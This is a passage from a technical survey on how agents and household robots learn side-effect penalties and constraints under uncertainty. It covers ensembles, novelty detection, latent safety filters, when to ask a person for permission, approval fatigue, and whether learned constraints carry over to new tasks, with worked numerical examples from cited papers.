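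These figures fit the theory less closely than they seem to, because the confidence level is supposed to be the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, whereas the violation rate is the share of runs that break the true constraint. A learned constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to a violation in every run, or in none if the agent never goes near the boundary. A second measurement used 250 allowed and 250 forbidden runs to compare the predicted probability that a run is allowed with how often such runs were allowed. The method was better calibrated than the earlier Beta method for four of the five robots and about equally well calibrated for the pendulum. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the agent will respect the true constraint.

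The demonstrations in these tests came from trained programs. For *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) instead recorded 40 demonstrations per task from people steering simulated robots by keyboard. They compared the Beta method with their own, which trains a classifier to estimate how much a state resembles the demonstrated ones and doesn't estimate a constraint. For unfamiliar states, their method pushes the estimated long-term value of every action below the value at the most similar demonstrated state. Each cell gives the safety cost, then the task reward.

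| Task | No constraint | Beta method | Low values for unfamiliar states | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Push a box | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 0 / 7.5 |

The Beta method worked very well where the only danger was crossing a boundary. In the goal task, it was no safer than an agent with no constraint. In the last two tasks, it avoided most of the harm but failed at the tasks themselves. The alternative was more consistent, but it caused considerable harm in every task, even though the people it learned from had caused none. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs. For example, the alternative's measured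 harm in the button-pressing task averaged 70, with a standard deviation of 73.

Papadopoulos and Vouros object that such methods score a whole run by multiplying the values of φ for its steps. A 100-step run with φ = 0.99 at every step scores only 0.37. If a single step has φ = 0.01, the whole run scores at most 0.01 whatever happens next, so the agent has little reason to return to safety. They also warn that a high reward can lead the agent through states where φ is near 0.5.

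### Disagreement between models

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For epistemic uncertainty they use dropout, which switches off a random part of a neural network each time it makes a prediction. If the predictions change a lot from one pass to the next, the data have not settled the answer. The measure is the mutual information between the network's weights and the answer:

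I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at a probability of 50 percent and 0 at certainty. If every pass predicts a 50 percent chance that an action is forbidden, both terms equal 1 bit, so I is 0 and all the uncertainty is noise. If half the passes predict 1 percent and the other half 99 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so I is 0.92 bits and nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic.

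To handle noise in the environment, the method estimates the distribution of future costs and constrains its worst part instead of its average. The agent therefore keeps some distance from forbidden cells in case it slips. In three grid worlds where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own, the full method broke the constraint in 7 to 38 percent of runs, compared with 19 to 53 percent for the Beta method.

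The method also generates artificial runs to reduce epistemic uncertainty. One generator imitates the demonstrations and another imitates the agent's own attempts, and each run's label depends on which generator produced it. In a grid world, this removed some unnecessary prohibitions in places where the demonstrator could have walked but didn't. But no person judged the artificial runs. They fill gaps between familiar examples, so a run that includes something of a new kind can make the network more confident without making it more accurate.

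An ensemble works like dropout but trains several separate models on the same data. A large disagreement between their predictions for a new input suggests that the data don't determine the answer. In the varnish example, about half of the decision trees predict a penalty of 0 for the unfamiliar floor and half predict 10. But straight lines fitted to the surface codes would all make the same wrong prediction, −5, because each line is fitted to the same three surfaces with the same codes.

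In the more realistic case of the blue vase, gradient descent changes the weights on "blue" and "vase" equally, so the difference between them stays fixed during training. If the ensemble members start with random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble predicts 5 ± 0.07 for the red vase, although the true penalty is 10. If the standard deviation is 10, it predicts 5 ± 7. The training data are the same in both cases, so the disagreement depends entirely on how the designer initialized the models.

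Ensembles of reward models share this weakness. If every member of an ensemble had learned to rely on colour in the cube experiments of Hwang and colleagues, they would all have agreed on the wrong cube after the colours were swapped. Different architectures or inputs could make such agreement less likely, but when members disagree, only new data can show which one is right.

### Distance from familiar examples

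A novelty detector measures how far a new input lies from the nearest training example, or how well a model of the training data can reproduce the input, without estimating the penalty. In the blue vase example, every training input was (1, 1) for a blue vase or (0, 0) for something else. The red vase is (0, 1), at distance 1 from both, so a detector would flag it even though the ensemble members agree.

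The harmless blue cushion, at (1, 0), is exactly as far away. Distance also depends heavily on what else the input contains. Suppose the robot records 50 further measurements of the room, such as brightness and wall colour, and each shifts by 0.3 in a new home. Every ordinary object there is at least 0.3 × √50 ≈ 2.1 away from the training data, while the red vase is about 2.3 away. It will be hard to set a threshold that flags the vase without also flagging the ordinary objects.

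Conformal calibration is a standard way to choose the threshold. The designer holds back some familiar examples, calculates a novelty score for each and sorts the scores. If there are 99 examples and the threshold is the 95th smallest score, a new familiar example has at most a 5 percent chance of scoring above it. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering the examples would not change their joint probability.

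That assumption fails under distribution shift. If the lighting in a new home increases all the scores, the robot may raise a false alarm at every step. The guarantee also doesn't cover new hazards, because the 99 examples include none. A detector guaranteed to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate on familiar inputs might catch all unfamiliar inputs or none.

Even a good novelty detector produces mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose 1 step in 200 involves something new, and the detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of familiar steps. In 10,000 steps it will raise 45 correct alarms and about 498 false ones. Many of the correct alarms will also be about new things that nobody minds.

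### Safety filters for robots

Robotics researchers have built these estimates into latent safety filters, which check an action before the robot carries it out. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short description called the latent state and predicts how actions will change it. A classifier trained on labelled failures then identifies whether a predicted state is a failure, such as a spill. The filter allows the proposed action if the robot could still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over.

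A world model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action will end safely. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicts the result of driving into that region, its prediction shows the car suddenly jumping to a safe place. A detector that checks only the predicted state would not flag anything unusual.

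Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the step itself. An ensemble predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each member gives a range of outcomes, so they can subtract the average entropy of the members from the entropy of the combined prediction, much as Xu and Liu do. The filter then uses this safety margin:

margin = min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

ℓ(z) is the classifier's score for the latent state z, which is negative for a known failure, u is the ensemble's uncertainty, ε is the threshold, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if u exceeds ε, so the robot plans to avoid unreliable predictions in the same way that it avoids spills.

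The threshold ε is set by conformal calibration on familiar data. The calibration uses whole runs because each step depends on those before it, so steps within a run are not exchangeable. With per-step thresholds, false alarms would also accumulate over a run. If steps were independent, a 5 percent per-step false-alarm rate would give a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps.

The tests covered three tasks with camera input, in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one task, a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga, and most ways for the tower to fall were missing from the training data. The filter detected potential failures early and proposed actions that kept the arm in familiar situations. This is better evidence about unfamiliar hazards than a test on new layouts. But the calibration controls only how often the filter accepts familiar steps, so we can't use it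 to predict how many hazards the filter would miss in a new environment, such as another kitchen.

Designers can also set a filter's threshold to keep the probability of accepting a failure below a chosen level, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes. This guarantee is closer to what an owner wants, but it requires examples of failures and holds only if future failures are exchangeable with them, so a robot calibrated on spilled drinks has no such guarantee for scratched varnish.

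The same paper measures how many false alarms a filter must raise due to the latent state. Because the robot can't tell rug from tiles, a filter that allows no damage has to reject every push.

Two other recent papers combine uncertainty with worst-case planning. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds the same kind of uncertainty term to its margin and considers a range of plausible next states. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, and uses the errors to decide how wide that range should be. Its technique, adaptive conformal inference, usually follows this rule:

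aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η(a − eₜ)

a is the error rate the designer will accept, aₜ is the rate used to set the range at step t, and eₜ is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the range and 0 if not. With a at 5 percent and η at 0.02, one miss lowers aₜ by 0.019, which widens the range, and each success raises it by 0.001. It takes 19 successes to undo one miss. The long-run error rate stays close to the target even if conditions change, but the filter adapts only after it has been wrong, which may be too late for an antique rug.

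All of these filters have a further problem when used with a side-effect penalty, because they measure how well the robot can predict what will happen rather than how well it knows whether people mind. A robot that has driven over varnish many times can predict its tracks perfectly without having any human judgements about them. The path of a bouncing rubber ball is hard to predict but harmless. The robot therefore needs separate uncertainty estimates for the world model and the penalty.

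### From an estimate to a penalty

An agent can handle an uncertain penalty by adding a multiple of the spread to the mean, using a high quantile of the predictions, or refusing to act when the spread is too large. With an ensemble of ten models in the box-pushing example, the spread for each surface is the standard deviation of the ten predictions.

| Surface | Predictions | Mean + 2 × spread | 90% quantile | Refuse if spread exceeds 3 |
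|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | All 0 | 0 | 0 | Penalty 0 |
| Doormat | All 5 | 5 | 5 | Penalty 5 |
| Silk rug | All 10 | 10 | 10 | Penalty 10 |
| Varnish, ensemble of trees | Five 0, five 10 | 15 | 10 | Refuse |
| Varnish, ensemble of lines | All −5 | −5 | −5 | Penalty −5 |

For the trees, adding the spread gives the varnish a higher penalty than any member predicts. This can help, because the varnish may be worse than the rug, and no tree can predict that. A quantile stays within the range of the members' predictions. Refusal is the strictest rule, but oddly it lets the robot cross the rug at a known penalty of 10 and not the varnish, which half the models predict is harmless. None of the rules helps with the ensemble of lines, which has no spread and still rewards the robot for crossing the varnish.

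A route's total penalty also depends on whether the agent adds the spread before or after it totals the penalties along the route. Suppose a route crosses eight different unfamiliar surfaces, each with a mean of 5 and a spread of 5. If the agent adds twice the spread at each surface, the total penalty is 8 × 15 = 120. If it first totals each model's predictions, and the models' errors on different surfaces are unrelated, the mean is 40 and the spread is 5 × √8 ≈ 14, which gives a penalty of 68. If each model instead makes the same error on every surface, the spread is 40 and the penalty is 120 again.

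Refusal works only if the agent has something safe to do instead. Seo and colleagues train a backup policy for this purpose. A robot arm can usually move back to where it came from, but a robot that notices the varnish halfway across it may do as much damage by turning back as by continuing.

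## When to ask and when to act without an answer

When a robot pushing a box reaches a floor with wet varnish, it can push the box across, stay off the floor, or ask someone first. Asking is often better than acting or refraining, but every question takes someone's time, and the answer may come late or be wrong.

### What an answer is worth

As before, acting is worth B − pH on average and refraining is worth 0, where B is the benefit, H the harm and p the probability of harm. Let c be the cost of a question. If the person always answers correctly, the agent acts only when the effect is harmless, so asking is worth (1 − p)B − c. Asking therefore beats acting when

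p(H − B) > c

and beats refraining when

(1 − p)B > c

With B = 10, H = 200 and c = 1, asking is best whenever p lies between about 0.5 and 90 percent.

| Probability of harm | Act | Refrain | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.6 | 0 | 9.0 | Act |
| 1% | 8.0 | 0 | 8.9 | Ask |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | Ask |
| 50% | −90 | 0 | 4.0 | Ask |
| 95% | −180 | 0 | −0.5 | Refrain |

The width of this range matters because agents estimate p badly for things nobody has judged. An agent that can't ask has to determine whether p is above or below 5 percent. If it can ask, a rougher estimate is enough, because asking is the right choice whether p is 2 percent or 50 percent.

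An answer is most valuable at p = 5 percent, where it saves the agent 9.5 points compared with either acting or refraining. If the agent loses more than 9.5 points by asking, it should not ask at any value of p. A delivery robot could easily lose more than that by waiting an hour for a reply, or by waiting briefly halfway across the varnish.

### One answer, many cases

An answer is worth more if the agent can reuse it. If the robot will cross the same floor 20 times and would otherwise never find out whether people mind, one answer settles all 20 decisions. Asking is then better than acting without an answer if p is above about 0.03 percent.

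The danger is that later cases may differ from the first. Suppose the robot has 20 boxes to move, each worth 10 points, and the owner permits it to move the first, which holds books. The robot can apply that answer to all the boxes or ask about each one. The table gives the total score, assuming the robot would break any wine glasses it moved and lose 200 points.

| | All 20 boxes hold books | One later box holds wine glasses |
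|---|---|---|
| One question | 199 | −1 |
| Twenty questions | 180 | 170 |

Generalizing across the boxes gains 19 points if they are all alike and loses 171 if one contains glasses, so it raises the expected score only if the chance of glasses is below 10 percent.

The robot can also generalize a refusal too far. If the glasses are in the first box and the robot applies the owner's "no" to all 20, it leaves 19 boxes of books where they are. It again scores 171 points less than if it had asked about each box. The owner will certainly mention broken glasses, but may not notice that the robot could have moved the books.

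### Finding a safe plan with few questions

The default-deny planner from 2018 treats unknown features as locked, and its method for choosing questions assumes that the robot already has a permitted route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. The robot must find a permitted route to its goal, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

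In the worked example, a robot has two routes to a switch. Both go through a door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The robot assigns a 50 percent probability to being allowed to open the door, and 60 percent each to being allowed to cross the carpet and being allowed to move the box.

An obvious heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it most likely to be free. That means starting with the carpet. If the carpet is free, a question about the door settles the matter, for a total of two. If it is locked, the robot asks about the box, and if the box is free it still has to ask about the door. The average is

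0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24

It is better to ask about the door first. Half the time the answer is no, and the robot can stop after one question because both routes need the door. Otherwise it asks about the carpet, and about the box only if the carpet is locked:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

Trying every order of questions takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues use a score. To prove that no route exists, the robot needs a locked feature on every route. To prove that one exists, it needs a free feature in every blocking set, meaning a minimal group of features that would close all the routes if they were all locked. Here the blocking sets are the door alone, and the carpet together with the box. The score of a feature is

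P(free) × share of blocking sets that contain it + P(locked) × share of routes that need it

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the carpet and the box score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the door.

The score can give a poor order of questions when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door has a 90 percent chance of being free and the carpet and box have a 10 percent chance each, the score still ranks the door first, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. Since there is probably no permitted route, the robot should try to prove that by asking about the carpet and then the box, which takes 2.09 questions on average. A second, slower score that estimates how many questions remain under each outcome produces this order.

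In random 6 by 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, choosing questions by either score took nearly as few questions as the best possible order. With 14 carpets, calculating that order took about 41 seconds per question, much longer than calculating either score.

The robot needs a probability for each feature, and a new kind of object gives it little to base one on. A bad guess only makes it ask more questions. A robot that believed the second set of probabilities when the first was right would ask 2.24 questions instead of 1.7, but it still wouldn't touch anything without permission. The other assumptions matter more for safety. They are that someone has listed the features, that the person understands each question, and that an answer about one carpet reveals nothing about the next. Because of the last assumption, the robot can't overgeneralize an answer, but it also can't use one to avoid asking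 about similar objects.

### Asking about runs that look new

An agent that learns a penalty from a reviewer can ask fewer questions by showing the reviewer only what is new. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, NeurIPS 2024), the agent selects runs after each round of training that contain at least a set number of novel states, meaning states that no earlier feedback covered. The reviewer marks each run, or each segment of it, as safe or unsafe. As the agent settles into familiar behaviour, fewer runs meet the threshold and the questions eventually stop.

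In continuous worlds almost every state is new in some decimal place, so the method first turns each state into a short code:

code(s) = sign(A s)

A is a matrix of random numbers with one row for each digit of the code, and each digit is +1 or −1. States that point in similar directions tend to get the same code.

In the blue vase example, the states (1, 1) for a blue vase and (0, 1) for a red one are 45 degrees apart, so each digit of their codes differs with probability 45/180, or 25 percent. With 8 digits, there is a 10 percent chance that the codes match and the red vase counts as familiar. With 16 digits, the chance falls to 1 percent, but a longer code also makes more ordinary variation look new, so the agent asks more questions.

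The method used about 1,950 questions on average and produced better agents than random selection or selection by the model's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000 questions. That comparison used only three training runs per method. In seven tasks where no violation was acceptable, agents trained this way broke the constraint in at most 1.9 percent of steps. In one walking task they earned 2,783 points, compared with 2,947 for the best agent that had the true costs. In the two block-pushing tasks, they earned about a quarter as much as the best such agent in one and about half as much in the other.

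Labelling whole segments takes less effort than labelling each step, but it doesn't show which state was unsafe. If a robot crosses tiles and then a rug, an "unsafe" label covers both. Chirra and colleagues' method counts a state as unsafe if it appears in more unsafe segments than safe ones, so the tiles count as safe only after they appear in enough safe segments. They prove that the method errs only by treating safe states as unsafe, provided that every state has received some feedback. The proof therefore doesn't cover a surface that appears for the first time after training. They had to collect a label for every step in the tasks with small obstacles and in simulated driving.

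### Asking before anything happens

A reviewer who sees a run afterwards can't prevent the damage in it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the agent invent runs and ask about those. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of which situations are realistic and what actions do in them. It then searches for the run τ that maximizes

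J(τ) + λ log P(τ)

where P(τ) is how likely the run is under the model, J(τ) is how useful a label would be, and λ sets how realistic the run has to be. The method uses four versions of J in turn. They favour runs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, runs that the current reward model rates highly, runs that it rates badly, and runs unlike any already labelled. The highly rated runs matter because they let a person catch a false reward before a real agent pursues it.

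In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started near the goal during training, but in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could request feedback only on runs the agent had actually made. They learned of no unsafe states because the agent rarely came near the trap in training, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

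Most of that advantage came from asking about places the agent hadn't visited. When Reddy and colleagues let a comparison method pick random positions anywhere on the map, it also learned about the map, but more slowly.

The trap was also in a new location but of a familiar kind. Each state was a pair of coordinates, so the agent could specify any point in the square without having seen it. In a second test, a reward model started from images of the digits 5 to 9 and then had to classify 0 to 4. This was less demanding than it first looks, because the researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits. A generator trained only on blue vases might not be able to draw a red one.

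People need to understand a hypothetical run to label it, and the researchers note that unrealistic runs can be hard to judge. The best value of λ, which controls how realistic the runs must be, differed between tasks. In the trap test, the method worked only when runs could be unrealistic, while in a car-racing game it did best when every run had to be feasible. A program with access to the true reward gave all the labels, so the experiments don't show how often a person would be confused.

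### Knowing what it knows

Several theorems describe when an agent can avoid mistakes by asking only a few questions. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines the simplest setting. An algorithm receives inputs one at a time, and for each it must either predict the answer or output "I don't know" and then receive the answer. With high probability, every prediction must be accurate to within ε, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound. The inputs may come in any order, even one designed to cause mistakes, so the requirement also covers inputs unlike the early ones.

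For a weighted sum of features and exact answers, linear algebra is enough. The algorithm predicts only if the new input is a combination of inputs it already has answers for. After feedback about blue vases alone, a red vase is not such a combination, so the robot asks. Once it knows that the red vase also has a penalty of 10, it can work out the blue cushion:

cushion (1, 0) = blue vase (1, 1) − red vase (0, 1), so its penalty is 10 − 10 = 0

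With d features, the algorithm needs at most d questions. It improves on an ensemble of similar models, which might all give the red vase a penalty of 5 and so never prompt a question.

The algorithm's predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only if the true penalty is among the functions it considers. A weighted sum of inputs, for example, can't represent harm that comes only from their combination. Suppose one input is for pushing a box and another is for being on the rug, and people have approved each on its own. The algorithm then predicts a penalty of 0 + 0 = 0 for pushing the box across the rug and doesn't ask, although the true penalty is 10.

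Considering more functions solves this but can require far more questions. In the worst case, an algorithm that allows for any of |H| functions needs |H| − 1 questions. For example, if exactly one combination of ten yes-or-no features is harmful, there are 1,024 possible functions. Learning that a combination is harmless rules out only one of them, so the robot may have to ask 1,023 questions.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show how much a few mistakes would save. Their algorithm keeps a pool of candidate functions and follows the majority if only a few candidates disagree, since a mistake would then eliminate almost the whole pool. If many disagree, it outputs "I don't know". For 1,000 candidates, their bounds come to roughly these numbers:

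| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 |

If the robot loses 1 point for each question and 190 for each mistake, the strategy with the lowest worst-case loss allows one mistake and loses at most 235 points, compared with 999 for always asking. If the mistake would destroy something worth 20,000 points, the robot should ask all 999 questions. Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the right answer is revealed after every prediction, but a household robot that wrongly avoids a harmless object gets no such correction.

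### Pessimism and a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a result about events that nobody has listed. Their agent keeps many models of how the world might work, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It lets a mentor pick the action instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan of its own looks worthless in the worst case.

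Take any event E that has never happened, such as the robot pushing a box through varnish. Among the agent's models is a copy of the true world in which everything is the same until E happens, after which all rewards are 0 forever. Nothing the agent has observed counts against this copy, since the two worlds have been identical so far. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent plans for, so any plan that immediately causes E looks worthless. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

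1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave the copy. If w is 1 percent, a β of 99 percent guarantees nothing, while 99.99 percent guarantees a 99 percent chance of avoiding E. A realistic agent would spread its belief over vastly more models, so w would be tiny and β would have to be closer still to 1.

The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the models are rich enough to detect E from the agent's observations and actions. It therefore doesn't cover ruining an antique rug that looks just like a cheap copy. It also covers only events that the mentor won't cause. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of a request falls towards 0. Cohen and Hutter can't say how soon this happens, and the calculation is intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

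The agent assumes nothing about similar states. It is wary of varnish because one of its models predicts that varnish would be disastrous, and it is wary of every harmless novelty for the same reason. By default, it avoids anything without a precedent until the mentor sets one.

### Answers that carry over to nearby states

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) wanted an agent that asks for help less and less often but is almost as safe as its mentor from the start. At each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

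Their central assumption, local generalization, is that an answer given in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and m(x) and m(x′) are what the mentor would do in situations x and x′. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.5 apart, doing in x what the mentor would do in x′ changes the risk by at most 5 percentage points.

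Without this assumption, a single wrong action anywhere might be fatal. The agent would have to match the mentor at every step, and Plaut and colleagues show that it can't do this by asking only a few questions, even if the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

Local generalization alone isn't enough. By their first theorem, if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls towards 0, worst-case regret approaches 1, so in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section in any other. Each wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the risk accumulates because the agent takes so many.

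With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the agent asks no questions in at least 90 percent of the sections. It guesses in those sections and is wrong on about half the steps, which adds up to about 450,000 errors. The average risk per error is 0.0025 percent, so the chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some of these classes, it also assumes that the situations are not too concentrated in a few spots. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and occasionally asks the mentor at random to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. The random questions keep errors rare, and the distance rule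 keeps each error small. As the number of steps T grows, both regret and the share of steps with a question go to 0.

They do so very slowly if a situation has many dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), and the bound on regret shrinks as T to the power −1/(2n + 1). For a million steps, ignoring all other factors, that gives:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question | Regret |
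|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 93% | 0.87 |

These are growth rates of upper bounds rather than predictions, but they offer little comfort for an agent that works from camera images.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn a reward and whose actions permanently change their surroundings. They defend local generalization with an example from X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a better description would place the two spots far apart, and the agent only needs some way to tell how far a new case is from familiar ones.

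The difficulty is then in choosing how to measure distance. The agent has to treat 3.1 mm as unfamiliar before anyone has told it about the jump. If distance were based on the robot's camera images, the antique rug would be very close to its cheap copy, and the robot would apply permission for one to the other. Current systems also have trouble recognizing the limits of their knowledge. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five.

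### When the person answers wrongly

The calculation at the start assumed perfect answers. Now let the person approve a harmful effect by mistake with probability e. Asking is then worth

(1 − p)B − pe(H − B) − c

With the same values of B, H and c, the range in which asking is best shrinks quickly:

| Harmful effects approved by mistake | Asking is best for p between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% and 90% |
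| 20% | 0.7% and 19% |
| 50% | 1.1% and 8.6% |
| 90% | Never |

If the person permits a fifth of harmful effects, an agent that thinks harm is 30 percent likely should hold back without asking. An inattentive person's permission is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and a robot that treats it as certain will take more risks than one that had nobody to ask.

Asking several people, or the same person on different days, helps if their errors are independent, but it takes many answers. By the bound that Li and colleagues use, an agent needs 185 answers to estimate, within 10 percentage points and with 95 percent confidence, what share of people would object. For a weighted sum of d features, noise raises their bound on the number of questions from d to a number that grows with the cube of d. Repeating the question doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake, for example because a sofa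 hides half of the rug.

Frequent requests can cause errors through approval fatigue, in which a person starts approving requests without looking. More than nine in ten alarms from the novelty detector in the previous section concerned familiar things. If those things were harmless, a person who approved every request would be right at least that often, and would soon have little reason to look. This section's experiments on questions can't measure how quickly approval fatigue sets in, because programs supplied the answers. The study by Anand and colleagues did involve 30 people, and its method allowed for the chance that a person won't answer, but careless approval is a bigger problem than an unanswered question.

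A simple model shows why the agent should ration its requests. Each day a robot meets 100 unfamiliar effects, of which 10 have a 20 percent chance of harm and 90 have a 1 percent chance. Each effect is worth asking about when considered on its own. If the owner examines every request, asking about all 100 is worth 871 points a day, compared with 790 for asking about the 10 risky ones and acting without asking on the other 90.

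But suppose the owner has the patience to examine only 10 requests a day and approves the rest automatically. If the robot asks about everything and the owner examines 10 requests at random, about 2.6 harmful effects a day get through, and the total falls to 375. If it asks only about the 10 risky effects, the owner examines all of them, 0.9 harmful effects a day get through, and the total is still 790. When deciding whether to ask, an agent should therefore consider how much attention the question would take away from other questions, which it will miss if it evaluates each request separately.

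It also matters whether a system asks a person to choose an action or to approve one. In the theorems on mentors, the person chooses the action, but most systems that ask for permission propose an action and wait for approval. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have carried it out. For example, an owner might approve a 30-step plan that includes a step across the varnish, but would have walked around the varnish without thinking about it. Asking the owner to demonstrate the route takes longer than asking for approval, so it makes most sense where the harm would be permanent.

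## Tests of learned constraints in changed tasks and environments

A household robot that has learned to keep boxes off the rug will eventually get another task, and its owner will expect it to keep them off the rug then too. In a test of reuse, researchers give the learned penalty function to an agent with a new task, body or surroundings, and measure how much harm the agent causes and how much reward it earns. An accuracy test doesn't show this, because it compares the function's predictions with people's judgements only in the task that supplied the feedback.

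A function can pass the first test and fail the second because some mistakes make no difference in the original task. Suppose the learned constraint wrongly forbids entering the study. This has no effect while the robot works only between the front door and the kitchen, but it stops the robot from fetching a book from the study when the owner asks for one.

### How a new task can outbid a penalty

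Suppose a robot loses 10 points for pushing a box across a rug. In its first task, the shortcut across the rug gains 4 points over the detour, so crossing is worth 4 − 10 = −6 and the robot goes around. Its next task is urgent and the same shortcut gains 15 points, so crossing is worth 15 − 10 = 5 and the robot crosses. A constraint against pushing the box across the rug would rule out the shortcut in both tasks.

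| Situation | With a penalty of 10 | With a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut gains 4 | Detour | Detour |
| Shortcut gains 15 | Shortcut | Detour |
| Task is worth 15 and the rug is the only way | Shortcut | Task impossible |

The penalty may give the right result in the second row. If a dirty rug really is as bad as losing 10 points, the owner should accept it for a gain of 15, and the constraint gives up a net gain of 5. If the rug is an antique that no cleaner can restore, the constraint gives the better result.

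But there may be little evidence for a penalty of 10. A demonstrator who gives up 4 points to avoid the rug shows only that crossing it is worse than losing 4 points, so any larger penalty explains the detour equally well. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example in which the shortest path earns 10, the second shortest earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.1 on the shortest path explains this. But if the second path earns 8.8 in a new environment, just 0.2 less, the penalty no longer keeps the agent off the shortest path, which is still worth 10 − 1.1 = 8.9.

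Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues argue for learned constraints because they keep a behaviour disabled in a new environment, whereas a learned punishment may fail to stop it, depending on how the environment works and what else it rewards. This is right about strict constraints, but a learned constraint may still disable the wrong behaviour.

The two are also closer in practice than the argument suggests. Many agents with a constraint train on the task reward minus λ times the cost of breaking the constraint, and adjust λ after each round of training:

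λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and the limit is the average cost the agent may incur. Suppose each crossing costs 1, the limit is 0, η is 1 and λ starts at 10. In the urgent task the robot crosses, so λ rises by 1 each round until it passes 15, when the robot takes the detour. Such a constraint is a penalty whose weight the agent adjusts for each task. If a designer copies the old λ along with the cost, the penalty is fixed again.

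The cost limit also matters. A neural network's estimated cost is never exactly 0, so no plan would meet a limit of 0. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a very small positive limit. With a limit of 0.05 and a cost of 1 per crossing, the robot could cross the rug in one run out of 20, and it has a reason to do so because the shortcut is worth 15 points.

Copying the demonstrator's actions avoids the choice between penalty and constraint, but it generalizes even less well. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) examines an agent that copies the demonstrator in states the demonstrator visited and acts at random everywhere else. In a new environment, much of the agent's behaviour can be meaningless.

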